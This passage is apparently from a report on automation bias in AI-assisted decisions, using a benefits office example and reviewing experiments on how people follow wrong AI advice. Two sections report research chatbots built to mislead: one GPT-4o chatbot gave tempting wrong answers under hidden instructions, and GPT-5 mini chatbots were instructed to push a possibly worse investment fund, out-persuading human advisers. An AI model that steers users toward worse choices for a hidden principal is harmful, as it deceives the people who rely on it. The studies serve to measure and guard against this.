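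Across the ten sets, people who disagreed with a correct AI adopted its answer only 34 per cent of the time, whereas a tie-breaker working alone reached the correct answer 71 per cent of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who had been right kept their answer 80 per cent of the time, but tie-breakers reached the correct answer only 47 per cent of the time, because they often made mistakes on the same cases as the AI. The tree did better overall because the AI was right in 77 per cent of cases.

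The earlier table of 100 benefits decisions shows how this works. The official and the system were both right in 58 cases, only the official in 12 and only the system in 22, so the office's total of right decisions is

with advice: 58 + 12 × (share of wrong answers the official rejects) + 22 × (share of right answers the official accepts)

with a third person: 58 + 12 × (third person's accuracy on those 12) + 22 × (third person's accuracy on those 22)

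With advice, the official has to judge the system's answer, while the third person only has to judge the file. The officials in the example got 76 files right after seeing the answers. With a third person, the total would be about 79 at the rates that Berger and colleagues found, 47 and 71 per cent. It would be about 82 if the third person were right 70 per cent of the time on every kind of file, but the files on which an official and a system disagree are seldom typical. A total of 79 is better than with advice, but one fewer than the system would get right alone, and it takes 34 extra human judgments. Neither arrangement can correct the eight files that the official and the system both got wrong.

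Whether the tree is more accurate than advice depends on how good the tie-breaker is. Berger and colleagues divided people into low, middle and high performers. With a high performer as tie-breaker, the tree was 5.6 to 17 points more accurate than advice, depending on how good the first person was. With a low performer, it was one to three points less accurate. An office should therefore give the disagreements to its best official, who then sees only a minority of the files.

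The companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), compares the tree with a majority vote of three people. Across six datasets, the tree was up to 10 points more accurate and used 28 to 44 per cent fewer human judgments. It works best when the machine is about as accurate as the people but makes different mistakes. If the machine and the people tend to misread the same files, the tree can't beat both the machine alone and the human vote. A system trained on the office's own past decisions could well share its officials' mistakes.

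Nobody in either paper worked within a tree. The tie-breakers in the data judged each case without knowing that anyone had disagreed about it. A second official who receives only disputed files will know that each one is disputed, and if the file shows which verdict came from the system, the machine's answer will influence the second judgment. The office can prevent this by withholding both verdicts and mixing in some undisputed files.

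### Sequential unmasking

Forensic laboratories faced the same problem before they used AI. An examiner who has seen a suspect's sample may start to see its features in an unclear trace from the crime scene. In *sequential unmasking*, which Krane and colleagues proposed for DNA evidence in 2008, the examiner interprets the trace and records the interpretation before seeing the suspect's profile. The examiner receives other case information later, in a planned order, and only if needed. A later version, linear sequential unmasking, lets examiners revise their first interpretation but has them document what they changed.

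The procedure makes examiners record the features they found as well as their conclusion, whereas a mark of "low" records only the conclusion. If the benefits official writes "two missed appointments, both explained by a hospital letter; payslips in order" before seeing the system's mark, a later reader can tell whether the mark changed the official's view of the evidence. Recording features also makes the first judgment harder to fake, because an official in a hurry can type "medium" on every file just to see the system's mark, but has to open a file to describe it.

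Sometimes examiners can't work without the machine's answer because it is the material they have to examine. Police computers search databases for fingerprints that resemble one from a crime scene and return a list of candidates, with the most similar first. The psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues (2012) gave 23 fingerprint examiners a total of 3,680 lists as part of their normal work and varied the position of the true match. Its position affected how often the examiners missed it. They were also more likely to identify the wrong person's print when it was near the top of the list, even when the true match was further down.

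The order of these prints was enough to influence experts, even though the computer had given no verdict on any of them. An agency could reduce the effect by having examiners mark up the crime-scene print before they see any candidates, and by shuffling the list and removing the similarity scores. This would take more time, since examiners could no longer expect to find the likeliest candidates first.

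### Choosing an arrangement

The choice depends mainly on whether the office wants the machine to help the official or the official to check the machine.

If an agency wants the system's help, and the system was more accurate than the agency's officials in a fair test on similar files, the agency can show officials the answer with the case or on request. It should then expect officials to miss most of the system's mistakes, and it shouldn't count their agreement as evidence that the answer is right.

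An agency that wants the official's judgment to serve as an independent check should hide the system's answer until the official has recorded that judgment. When there are many files and mistakes are fairly minor, it can show the answer only when the official and the system disagree, and have someone review a random sample of the files on which they agreed. When mistakes are serious, it should send disagreements to a capable second official who has seen neither verdict.

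Even that arrangement has a weakness if the office is mainly worried about the system's mistakes, because tie-breakers often repeat them. An office that could wrongly stop someone's benefits might instead act only when the official and the system have separately rated the claimant high risk. It would then miss more of the claimants who really are high risk.

None of these experiments followed people through months of work with the same system. Over that time, officials may learn to trust it more or to treat the first judgment as a formality. In *Anchor-In-The-Loop*, Suffel (2026) plans to vary the order and warnings about accuracy over repeated forecasts, but has not yet reported results.

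Whenever officials judge first, the office has to store that judgment separately from any revision. In Agudo's judge-first group, 49 judgments on the last case were correct before revision and 32 were correct after it. A system that overwrote the first entry would have kept only the 32, with no sign that anyone had changed their mind. The first entry also lets the office calculate the weight of advice, measure how often officials are right when they disagree with the system, and notice if they are getting worse at judging files alone.

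Storing the first judgment achieves little if the office then acts only on the revised one. The office should use the first judgment to decide whether a file goes to a second official, since a revision towards the system's answer can hide the original disagreement. It should also combine the first judgment with the system's score, because using the revised one would count the system's answer twice.

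## Deciding what to show with the answer

When the official sees the system's mark, the screen can also show information such as the system's accuracy, its confidence about this file, a warning or an explanation. Designers usually add these to stop people from following wrong answers. But Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) point out in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* that such additions have not been rigorously tested for whether they lead to appropriate reliance, which includes accepting the answer when it is right.

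Information shown with the answer can reduce overreliance and still do harm if it raises underreliance slightly. Suppose the system is right on 90 files in 100. A new warning cuts the share of wrong answers that officials accept from 30 to 18 per cent, but raises the share of right answers they reject from 5 to 7 per cent. In every 100 files, the warning prevents 1.2 mistakes and causes 1.8. At this accuracy, the warning reduces total mistakes only if overreliance falls by more than nine times as many percentage points as underreliance rises. A smaller fall may be enough if accepting a wrong answer is a more serious mistake than rejecting a right one.

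### An accuracy rate

Stating the system's accuracy helps most clearly when the system is poor. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people tried to tell truth from lies in written discussions and could consult an AI adviser of inferior, average or superior accuracy. When people with an inferior adviser knew nothing about its quality, they did worse than they could have on their own. Their performance recovered once the researchers disclosed the adviser's accuracy.

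People may ignore a good system even after reading how accurate it is. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) describes a study that used familiar analogies to explain a system's accuracy to people making loan predictions. The analogies could make the figure easier to understand, but they did not lead people to rely on the system appropriately. The researchers suspect that people relied on it too little because they overestimated their own ability. An official who wrongly believes they are right on 95 files in 100 will see no reason to defer to a system that is right on 90. The office could therefore show officials their own record next to the system's.

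A vendor's figure needs more care because an inflated figure, like the one Rastogi and colleagues gave their participants, can increase overreliance without any change in the system.

An accuracy figure can be true and still mislead. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 claimants are high risk, and the system correctly classifies 90 per cent of them and 90 per cent of the rest. It correctly marks 45 claimants "high risk" and wrongly marks another 95. The vendor can truthfully advertise 90 per cent accuracy, yet only 32 per cent of the "high risk" marks are right. An official looking at such a mark needs the 32 per cent figure. The office can get that figure only from its own claimants, because it depends on what share of them are high risk.

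### Confidence in the case

A confidence value can show the official which files need a closer look, while an accuracy rate can't because it is the same on every file. The confidence value must be calibrated, meaning that the system is right on about 70 per cent of the files where it reports 70 per cent confidence, for example. The office can check this by grouping closed files by confidence value and counting the correct answers in each group.

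Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two doctors with training in AI judged six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendation on each. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The display used the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

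According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the light was red when the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange when it was at or above that level, and green only when it reached 100 per cent. Even the green light came with a standard caution.

Doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The overall score doesn't show whether they rejected more errors, made better use of correct advice, or both. The trial tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so either one may account for most of the improvement.

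The signals may work less well on a model's own mistakes. Other language models can probably spot an error that a researcher has added to a good recommendation. They are more likely to miss an error that ChatGPT made by itself, because language models learn from similar material and may make the same mistake. The doctor would then see a green light on a wrong recommendation.

### Warnings

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments on whether a warning stops people from adopting an AI's errors. Participants imagined they were clinicians and classified tissue samples as positive or negative for an invented disease by judging whether each sample contained more dark cells or more light ones. They first practised until they could do this.

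An AI then recommended a label for each of 60 samples. It was right on 50, and the ten it got wrong all had the same mix of colours, with 60 per cent of the cells in one shade and 40 per cent in the other. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI. Their mistakes on that same mix showed whether they had picked up the AI's error.

The warnings appeared once, before the first of the 60 samples. In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group read that "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong", another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy. The researchers had rounded the real error rate of 16.7%. The other two experiments, with people recruited online, used a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. Those without the warning read only that such systems can help reduce human error.

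| Mistakes on the mix the AI got wrong (per cent) | With the AI | After the AI was gone |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: told 20% wrong | 13 | 7 |
| First experiment: told 80% correct | 20 | 13 |
| First experiment: told nothing | 29 | 19 |
| Second experiment: general warning | 17 | 14 |
| Second experiment: no warning | 30 | 28 |
| Third experiment: general warning | 32 | 15 |
| Third experiment: no warning | 35 | 24 |
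| Third experiment: warned, but no AI at any stage | 4 | 6 |

(The figures for the second experiment are averages over people whose AI gave false alarms and people whose AI missed the disease. That difference had no significant effect.)

The general warning nearly halved the mistakes people made with the AI in the second experiment, but hardly reduced them in the third. Even with the warning, people in the third experiment made about eight times as many of these mistakes as people who had no AI. Once the AI was gone, the warned group did better and no longer differed significantly from people who had never seen the AI, while the unwarned group still did. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning protected people from carrying the AI's error into their later judgments. But the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other at that stage, so the evidence for lasting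 protection is weak.

The advice to state the error rate instead of the accuracy rate has a similar weakness. Only the "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the group told nothing, and only on the last five of the AI's ten errors. The two groups given a figure did not differ significantly from each other. An earlier study by Kim and Song, which Vicente and Matute cite, also found no difference between "20% error rate" and "80% accuracy". But people in that study who saw either figure were less likely to accept the AI's recommendations than people who saw none.

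None of the warnings noticeably increased mistakes on samples that the AI had labelled correctly. But this is a weak test for underreliance, because people could see the right answer for themselves and gained little from the AI when it was right. An official who can't easily judge a file has more to lose by rejecting a correct mark. Vicente and Matute also cite work by Gaba and colleagues in which an explicit warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

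People followed the AI's errors even when they knew it made them. In the third experiment, more than 80 per cent of those who used the AI said they had noticed errors, and their average estimates of its error rate were within four percentage points of the actual rate. In the first, the group that was told nothing gave the most accurate estimate and made the most mistakes. These people seem to have had no way to recognise the next error. A warning such as "this system often misreads a change of address" might help more, because it gives the official something specific to check. Vicente and Matute didn't test such a warning, and Suffel's planned experiment on repeated forecasts concerns warnings about accuracy.

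### Explanations

The evidence is mixed on whether explanations help people see where the system has gone wrong. Vicente and Matute list studies in which explanations reduced overreliance and others in which they increased it. They also cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that explanations did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together.

A wrong answer can come with an explanation in which every fact is true. Rønning (2026) wrote an example for a trial of managers' decisions, reported in *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment*. In it, a company has spent $90 million on a language model and needs another $10 million to launch it. A competitor already has a better and cheaper model, and the launch is forecast to lose money. The AI recommends launching anyway. It correctly states that the project is 90 per cent complete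 and that the remaining cost is small next to what has been spent. It also warns that stopping would be "loss aversion", and ends with a reminder that AI can make mistakes.

The $90 million is gone whatever the company does, so it should not affect the decision. The advice mistakenly treats the money already spent as a reason to spend more, but a manager who checked each figure would find nothing wrong. The advice also looks careful because it has the same headings as the sound advice Rønning wrote for other cases, including "bias risk" and "check".

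An explanation can influence how the official reads the file, as a mark can, but it gives the official more specific things to look for. An official who sees only the mark has to work out why the system might have given it, and may start to doubt the mark if no reason comes to mind.

How much a convincing explanation should reassure the official depends on how often wrong marks also come with one. Suppose the system is right 90 per cent of the time, and the official finds its explanation convincing for 95 per cent of correct marks and 90 per cent of wrong ones. A convincing explanation should then raise the official's confidence that the mark is right from 90 per cent to only about 90.5 per cent. If the official found the explanation convincing for just 30 per cent of wrong marks, that confidence should rise to about 97 per cent.

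Explanations are therefore most useful when they contain something the official can check, such as that the employer has no record of the payslips. An explanation like "The claimant's pattern of contact suggests elevated risk" gives the official nothing to look up.

### Evidence without a verdict

The office could also have the system point to evidence and leave out the mark. The official would see "two missed appointments, new address, payslips from one employer" and have to decide what these mean together. The official would have no "high" to confirm or move towards, and the system could still save them time by finding the relevant pages.

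Like hiding the mark, this reduces accuracy when the system's verdict is better than the official's. Which evidence is shown can also influence people, much as the order of the prints influenced Dror's fingerprint examiners. An official who sees two missed appointments but not the hospital's letter has received something close to a "high risk" mark. The system should therefore list evidence on both sides, and the official should still open the file, because the list will leave out anything the system didn't detect.

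### Questions that prompt reflection

A chatbot can ask people questions instead of answering theirs. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British consultancy, tested this in August 2025 with 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States, and reported the results in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). Participants were given short problems that tend to cause well-known errors of judgment. One group had no chatbot, a second could open one if they wished, and a third had to send the chatbot at least one message before answering. The fourth also had to send a message, but their chatbot had instructions to encourage reflection and not to give answers.

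The compulsory chatbot that gave answers had the largest effects on three of the problems.

| Problem | How BIT measured the error | No chatbot | Compulsory chatbot with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess how many babies are born in the US each day | Rise in the median guess when a random number shown first was 50,000 instead of 100 | 24,000 | 2,000 |
| Choose a taxi route after one bad trip on the better route | Extra share switching to the worse route because of that trip | 32 points | 10 points |
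| Choose between a hotel room already booked and a better, free one | Extra share keeping the hotel after paying 300 pounds or dollars instead of 30 | 29 points | 16 points |

The reflective chatbot didn't significantly reduce the error on the hotel problem, and on the taxi problem its users made the error more often than people whose chatbot gave answers. Its clearest effect was on a pair of moral dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five. Among people who first considered switching a train onto another track and then pushing a man in front of it, those who used the chatbot gave more similar answers to the two questions. BIT suggests that the chatbot made them think about what the cases had in common. More consistent answers aren't necessarily better, since the two acts may differ morally.

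The chatbot that gave answers had an advantage on problems where its answers were good. On the births question, for example, it could supply the figure, about 9,900. It did harm on a problem about magazine subscriptions, where one option was a decoy meant to make another look like a bargain. The chatbot identified the decoy and explained how it pushes people towards the more expensive subscription, then called that subscription the most logical choice. The decoy swayed people who had to use this chatbot but had no effect on people without one.

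People who had a chatbot available were more likely to give up before the end. Without a chatbot, 94 per cent finished, compared with 83 per cent of those who could choose whether to open one, 70 per cent of those who had to use the chatbot with answers, and 65 per cent of those with the reflective chatbot. The people who finished may have differed from those who gave up. Half of those who finished with the reflective chatbot had used a language model before, compared with 42 per cent of those who finished without a chatbot.

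Drop-out alone probably doesn't explain the taxi result. Suppose the chatbot with answers had no effect, and everyone who finished with it would also have finished without it. Of every 100 people who started without a chatbot, 94 finished. Seventy of them would also have finished with the chatbot, so they would have the same 10-point gap as the people who did. The other 24 would need a gap of 96 points, close to the largest possible, to bring the average up to 32. The same calculation for the hotel problem gives 67 points, which is less extreme but still unlikely.

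When BIT took the chatbots away and gave participants two new problems of the same kinds, the groups did not differ significantly. Neither the answers nor the questions seem to have taught people anything they could use without a chatbot.

An office that wants to add questions to a mark is in a different situation, because the official would see both and the mark might be wrong. BIT's trial doesn't show whether questions would help the official notice a wrong mark. The drop-out suggests that people find questions tiresome. Officials can't leave as easily as online volunteers, but they can type a few words to get past a question. A question that needs a fact from the file, such as "What explains the missed appointments?", is harder to dismiss that way than "Have you considered other possibilities?"

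### Training

Training people to question AI is an alternative to relying on what the screen shows. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan, from June to August 2025, that tested 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course. The course covered what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their output critically.

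The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. These were error-free for half the doctors and contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases for the other half. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70 per cent of the doctors in each group consulted the recommendations.

Doctors given error-free advice averaged 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with error-free advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice.

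These averages include the three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, and those cases were otherwise no harder than the rest, the group that received flawed advice diagnosed about 62 per cent of those cases correctly.

Automation bias explains only part of the fall from 90.5 to 62 per cent. Doctors who ignored the flawed advice completely would still have lacked the help that the other group received, and the trial had no group without ChatGPT to measure the effect of that. If doctors working alone would have been right in, say, 75 per cent of these cases, roughly half of the fall would come from lacking good advice and half from following bad advice.

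The trial also had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. It shows only that the doctors were still susceptible to automation bias after 20 hours of training, even with more than 12 minutes for each case. *Trust or Verify?*, the trial's protocol, lists limited time and fatigue on long shifts among the factors that can worsen this bias, so the same doctors might do less well in a busy clinic.

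### Good advice before bad

People who work daily with a system that is usually right may learn to stop checking it. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, people told nothing about the AI's accuracy made more mistakes on the second five cases it got wrong than on the first five. Mistakes rose in the same way for both groups that used the AI in the third experiment, but did not change significantly in the second experiment.

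Rønning designed his trial to test this directly. Participants with leadership experience decide three cases. The first two concern the price of a warehouse and the chance that a job candidate is as good as a test suggests. One group receives sound AI advice on both, while the other decides them alone. Everyone then answers the third case, sees the misleading advice to launch the $90 million project, and may change their answer. The main measure is whether people who received good advice earlier move further towards the bad advice.

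The trial's results are pending. Data collection ended on 1 September 2026 with 102 eligible leaders, about half the planned minimum of 200, so the trial could easily miss a small effect. According to the registration, Rønning will not treat a null result as evidence that no effect exists.

A positive result would also need careful interpretation, because the first group will have practised revising their answers after seeing advice, which may make them more willing to revise again. They will also have seen the AI solve two difficult problems correctly, which gives them some reason to trust it on a third. Following it would be a bias only if they gave its advice more weight than those two successes justify. Even reasonable trust of this kind is a problem for an office, because officials who check less after months of correct marks will be slower to notice when the system starts to fail.

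## When the user cannot check the system

An official who suspects that a system has started to fail usually can't inspect its code or training data, and might learn little from them anyway. But the official can still check other things, some of which require no technical knowledge.

### Four things to check

| What to check | The benefits official's question | What the official needs |
|---|---|---|
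| The answer itself | Would I reach the same result from the file? | Knowledge of the subject, and time |
| The facts fed in | Did the claimant really miss two appointments? | The file, and a list of the facts the system used |
| The record on cases like this one | How often is a "high risk" mark right for claimants like this? | Figures from someone who has tested the system |
| Features the system never saw | Is there something relevant in the file that the system couldn't use? | The file, and a list of the system's inputs |

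The facts behind an answer are the easiest part to check. If the system counted a cancelled appointment as a missed one, anyone who can read the file can find the mistake. But the answer can still be wrong when the facts are right.

How hard the answer is to check depends on the task. Anyone with a calculator can check a total. A "high risk" mark is a prediction, so nobody can check it when it is made. The official can only compare it with another judgment.

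Measuring the system's record takes technical skill, but the official only has to read the result and ask whether it covers cases like the current one. People often skip that question. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes a "fallacy of composition", in which people see an AI do well on a narrow task and infer broad abilities that nobody has tested. The paper suggests that thinking of AI as human-like makes this worse, because many human skills come from abilities that also help with other tasks. A colleague who reads payslips well can probably read a handwritten letter too, but a system tested only on payslips may not be able to.

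Looking for features the system never saw, one of Lange's conditions, needs no technical knowledge if the list of inputs is in plain words.

### Reasoning problems with an unreliable chatbot

People may not check an answer even when they could. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people short problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five.

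Some participants could consult a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short explanation. The three experiments and a small extra sample covered 1,372 people and 9,593 attempts at a problem. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in two of the experiments. The chatbot columns include people who could have opened the chatbot but didn't.

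| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, accuracy rose by 25 points when the chatbot was right and fell by 14 when it was wrong. (The paper's abstract gives the fall as 15.)

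Average confidence was 77 out of 100 among people with the chatbot and 65 among people without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence after every problem, and their ratings were about the same whether the chatbot had been right or wrong. However, an extra 10 points of confidence went with 22 per cent better odds of a correct answer.

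Press reports have focused on a different figure. According to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*, participants "accepted incorrect AI answers 80% of the time". That percentage covers only the problems on which people chose to open the chatbot, which they did a little more than half the time. People who trusted AI more opened it more often, so the figure is weak evidence of how everyone else would respond.

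The 80 per cent also includes people who would have made the same mistake alone. The chatbot's wrong answer was the one that tempts most people, and people without a chatbot got more than half of the problems wrong. In every 100 attempts where the chatbot was wrong, people opened it about 53 times and gave its wrong answer about 42 times, but there were only about 14 more wrong answers than without a chatbot. If the chatbot changed nothing for people who ignored or overrode it, about 28 of those 42 answers would have been wrong anyway.

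The comparison in the table avoids both problems because the study randomized who could use the chatbot and when it was wrong, and the percentages include everyone. The 14-point fall is therefore a better estimate of the harm.

Shaw and Nave call the behaviour "cognitive surrender", by which they mean adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. But the experiments recorded people's answers without measuring how closely they examined the AI's. Someone who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing would be recorded the same way as someone who copied the answer at once.

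They also write that such surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may be the best choice when the system is statistically better than the person. Wharton Executive Education (2026) makes the same point about well-defined tasks. The participants had some reason to expect a well-known chatbot to solve a short puzzle. Even with a chatbot that was wrong about half the time, they averaged about 51 per cent correct in the first experiment, compared with 46 per cent for people working alone. Its right answers helped more than its wrong answers hurt, because in many cases where it was wrong, people would have made a mistake anyway.

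### Time, money and ability

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each problem. Shaw and Nave conclude that the time limit reduced accuracy less when people had a correct chatbot, but the evidence for this is weak because it comes from participants who chose to open the chatbot at least twice. When the chatbot was right, their accuracy was 80 per cent without a time limit and 71 per cent with one, a fall of 9 points, compared with 14 points among people answering without a chatbot. In the combined analysis, which included everyone who had access, the time limit lowered accuracy by 13.5 points when the chatbot was right and by the same amount when there was no chatbot. People in a hurry were still far more accurate with a correct chatbot than with none.

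In the third experiment, with 450 participants, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer they gave and learned immediately whether they were right. This group overrode 42 per cent of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 20 per cent in the other group. They also followed correct answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

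The reward and feedback also helped people working without the chatbot, and helped them more than people given a wrong answer. As a result, a wrong chatbot answer left people about 19 points below the unaided level with the reward and feedback, and about 12 points below it without them. This comparison is rough because each person answered only one problem without the chatbot, but it suggests that the reward and feedback made people better at the problems without making a wrong answer less harmful. The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback helped more. An office could pay for accuracy, but it can't tell officials immediately whether a claimant was high risk.

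People who trusted AI more did worse when the chatbot was wrong. In the first experiment, one standard deviation more trust went with 64 per cent lower odds of a correct answer on those problems. A score one standard deviation higher on a short test of reasoning ability went with nearly double the odds, and the association with enjoying difficult thinking was almost as strong. These are only correlations. People who reason well can solve this kind of puzzle themselves, so they can check the chatbot's answer. Their advantage might disappear on a question that depends on a fact they don't know.

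In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested questions of that kind. They point out that Shaw and Nave did not measure whether people would decline to answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let them say they didn't know. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong.

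In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6 per cent. In a repeat, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent. In a later experiment, access to AI cut correct answers from 28 to 10 per cent and raised average confidence from about 30 to 76 out of 100. When people gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, those with AI got 17 per cent right but declined only 2 per cent of the questions. People also rarely declined when the AI's answer appeared without their asking for it.

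The results of Marcoccia and her co-authors show that people who can't check an answer seldom take this as a reason to hold back. The researchers go further, arguing that people were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants couldn't see that it was wrong, and someone who expects a chatbot to know about films has a reason to ask it.

### Choosing between two funds

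*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, University of Bayreuth, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants could check the advice with simple arithmetic. They decided how much of 100 units of money to invest in each of six periods, then chose between two funds that followed the same invented share index but charged different fees. Fund A took 2 units from each payment and 9 per cent of the final value, while Fund B took 6 units and 3 per cent.

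Fund A is better for payments up to 66 units, and fund B is better from 67. With payments of 45 units, fund A invests 43 and the investor keeps 91 per cent, or 39.1 before any growth. Fund B invests 39 and the investor keeps 97 per cent, or 37.8. With payments of 100, the figures are 89.2 for A and 91.2 for B. Both funds grow at the same rate, so the one with the higher figure pays more whatever the index does.

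Without advice, 63.7 per cent of investors chose the better fund. A second group could talk to a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The chatbot had instructions to promote one of the funds, picked at random. A third group talked to a human adviser who earned £2.50 if the investor chose the adviser's assigned fund. The table gives the percentage of investors who chose the better fund.

| Source of advice | Promoted the better fund | Promoted the worse fund |
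|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no stated owner | 87.2 | 34.4 |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0 | 35.2 |
| Paid lay adviser | 80.1 | 48.8 |
| Paid professional adviser | 82.2 | 38.4 |

The chatbots were clearly more persuasive than the lay advisers. The comparison with professionals is less certain because only 200 investors talked to one. When the professionals and the chatbots promoted the worse fund, the difference in their persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance.

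Investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, acting as the bank's representative, could earn a bonus that depended on their choice. Knowing this didn't make the chatbot less persuasive. But the investors didn't know which fund earned the bonus, so they couldn't tell whether to discount the advice or follow it. The experiment didn't test a notice that would have been easier to use, such as "the bank earns more if you choose fund A."

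To look for an explanation, the researchers had GPT-5 mini rate the transcripts for persuasiveness. The chatbots averaged 6.2 out of 9 and the human advisers 4.7. The same model wrote the chatbots' advice, so its ratings may reflect a bias toward its own style. Longer conversations don't explain the chatbots' advantage, since investors most often sent a single message to either kind of adviser.

Among investors whose payments made fund B the better choice, 87.7 per cent chose it without advice, but only about 48 per cent did so when a chatbot promoted fund A. Greubel and colleagues therefore question whether financial literacy alone can protect people. However, many of these investors may have chosen correctly without knowing why. Among people whose payments made fund A better, only 28.1 per cent chose it without advice. A habit of picking the fund with the lower percentage fee would explain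 both results, and someone relying on that habit has little basis for rejecting a chatbot's argument for the other fund.

The experiment also shows how a good test record can mislead. Before the experiment, the researchers asked the model to identify the better fund for 1,000 payment amounts, without telling it to promote either, and it was right 99 per cent of the time. An investor who had read that figure would have had good reason to trust the chatbot, but the chatbot was the same model with different instructions, so the figure didn't apply to it. A test result is useful only if it comes from the system as the office will use it.

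### Whether expertise protects

People who know the subject have some protection, since they can compare the machine's answer with what they see in the case. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed an AI had produced. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

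| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right (per cent) | Rated correctly when it was wrong (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of the mammograms wrong. Dratsch said in the Radiological Society of North America's *AI bias may impair accuracy* that he was surprised highly experienced radiologists were affected at all.

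Part of each fall may come from losing good advice, as in the trial of AI-trained doctors in Pakistan. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the system was simulated and that the first ten suggestions served to make it credible. The results therefore describe how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from AI, not how they work with a real product.

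Later experiments also found that experienced people are less swayed by a machine's wrong answer, and in some cases not swayed at all. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. Of the scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63 per cent as unremarkable when they worked alone, but only 23 per cent when they saw the AI's finding. Among moderately experienced readers, the figure fell from 60 to 47 per cent. Among very experienced readers, it was 63 per cent both times. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so these results can't show that very experienced readers are immune.

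*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a similar contrast among radiology trainees. In cancer cases, misleading AI estimates nearly halved the accuracy of those early in their training. Trainees who had completed a period of work in breast imaging did about as well with misleading estimates as with correct ones. Some of the beginners' difficulty was unrelated to AI, since they chose the right BI-RADS category in only 44 per cent of cancer cases even with correct estimates. More experienced pathologists likewise relied less on the AI in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment.

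Expertise in a subject is separate from expertise in the system. A radiologist may see that a suggestion doesn't fit the image without knowing how often the system makes that mistake, while an engineer may know its error rate for every type of scanner but be unable to read a mammogram. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a pilot experiment, therefore recorded radiologists' experience with mammograms separately from their experience with AI and older computer aids. A senior radiologist had told the researchers that many colleagues had bad experiences with the older aids and might distrust AI as a result. Bad experiences with one system could lead an expert to reject good answers from another.

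Neither kind of expertise fully makes up for a lack of the other. The doctors in Pakistan had some of both, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. A non-specialist has neither, but can get some of the engineer's knowledge by asking for the right figures.

### Checking a "match" or "high risk" label

Suppose the benefits office also has a system that compares each new claimant's photograph with those of existing claimants, to find people who claim under two names. An official with no technical training sees the word "match" beside a claimant's name. The vendor says the system is 99 per cent accurate.

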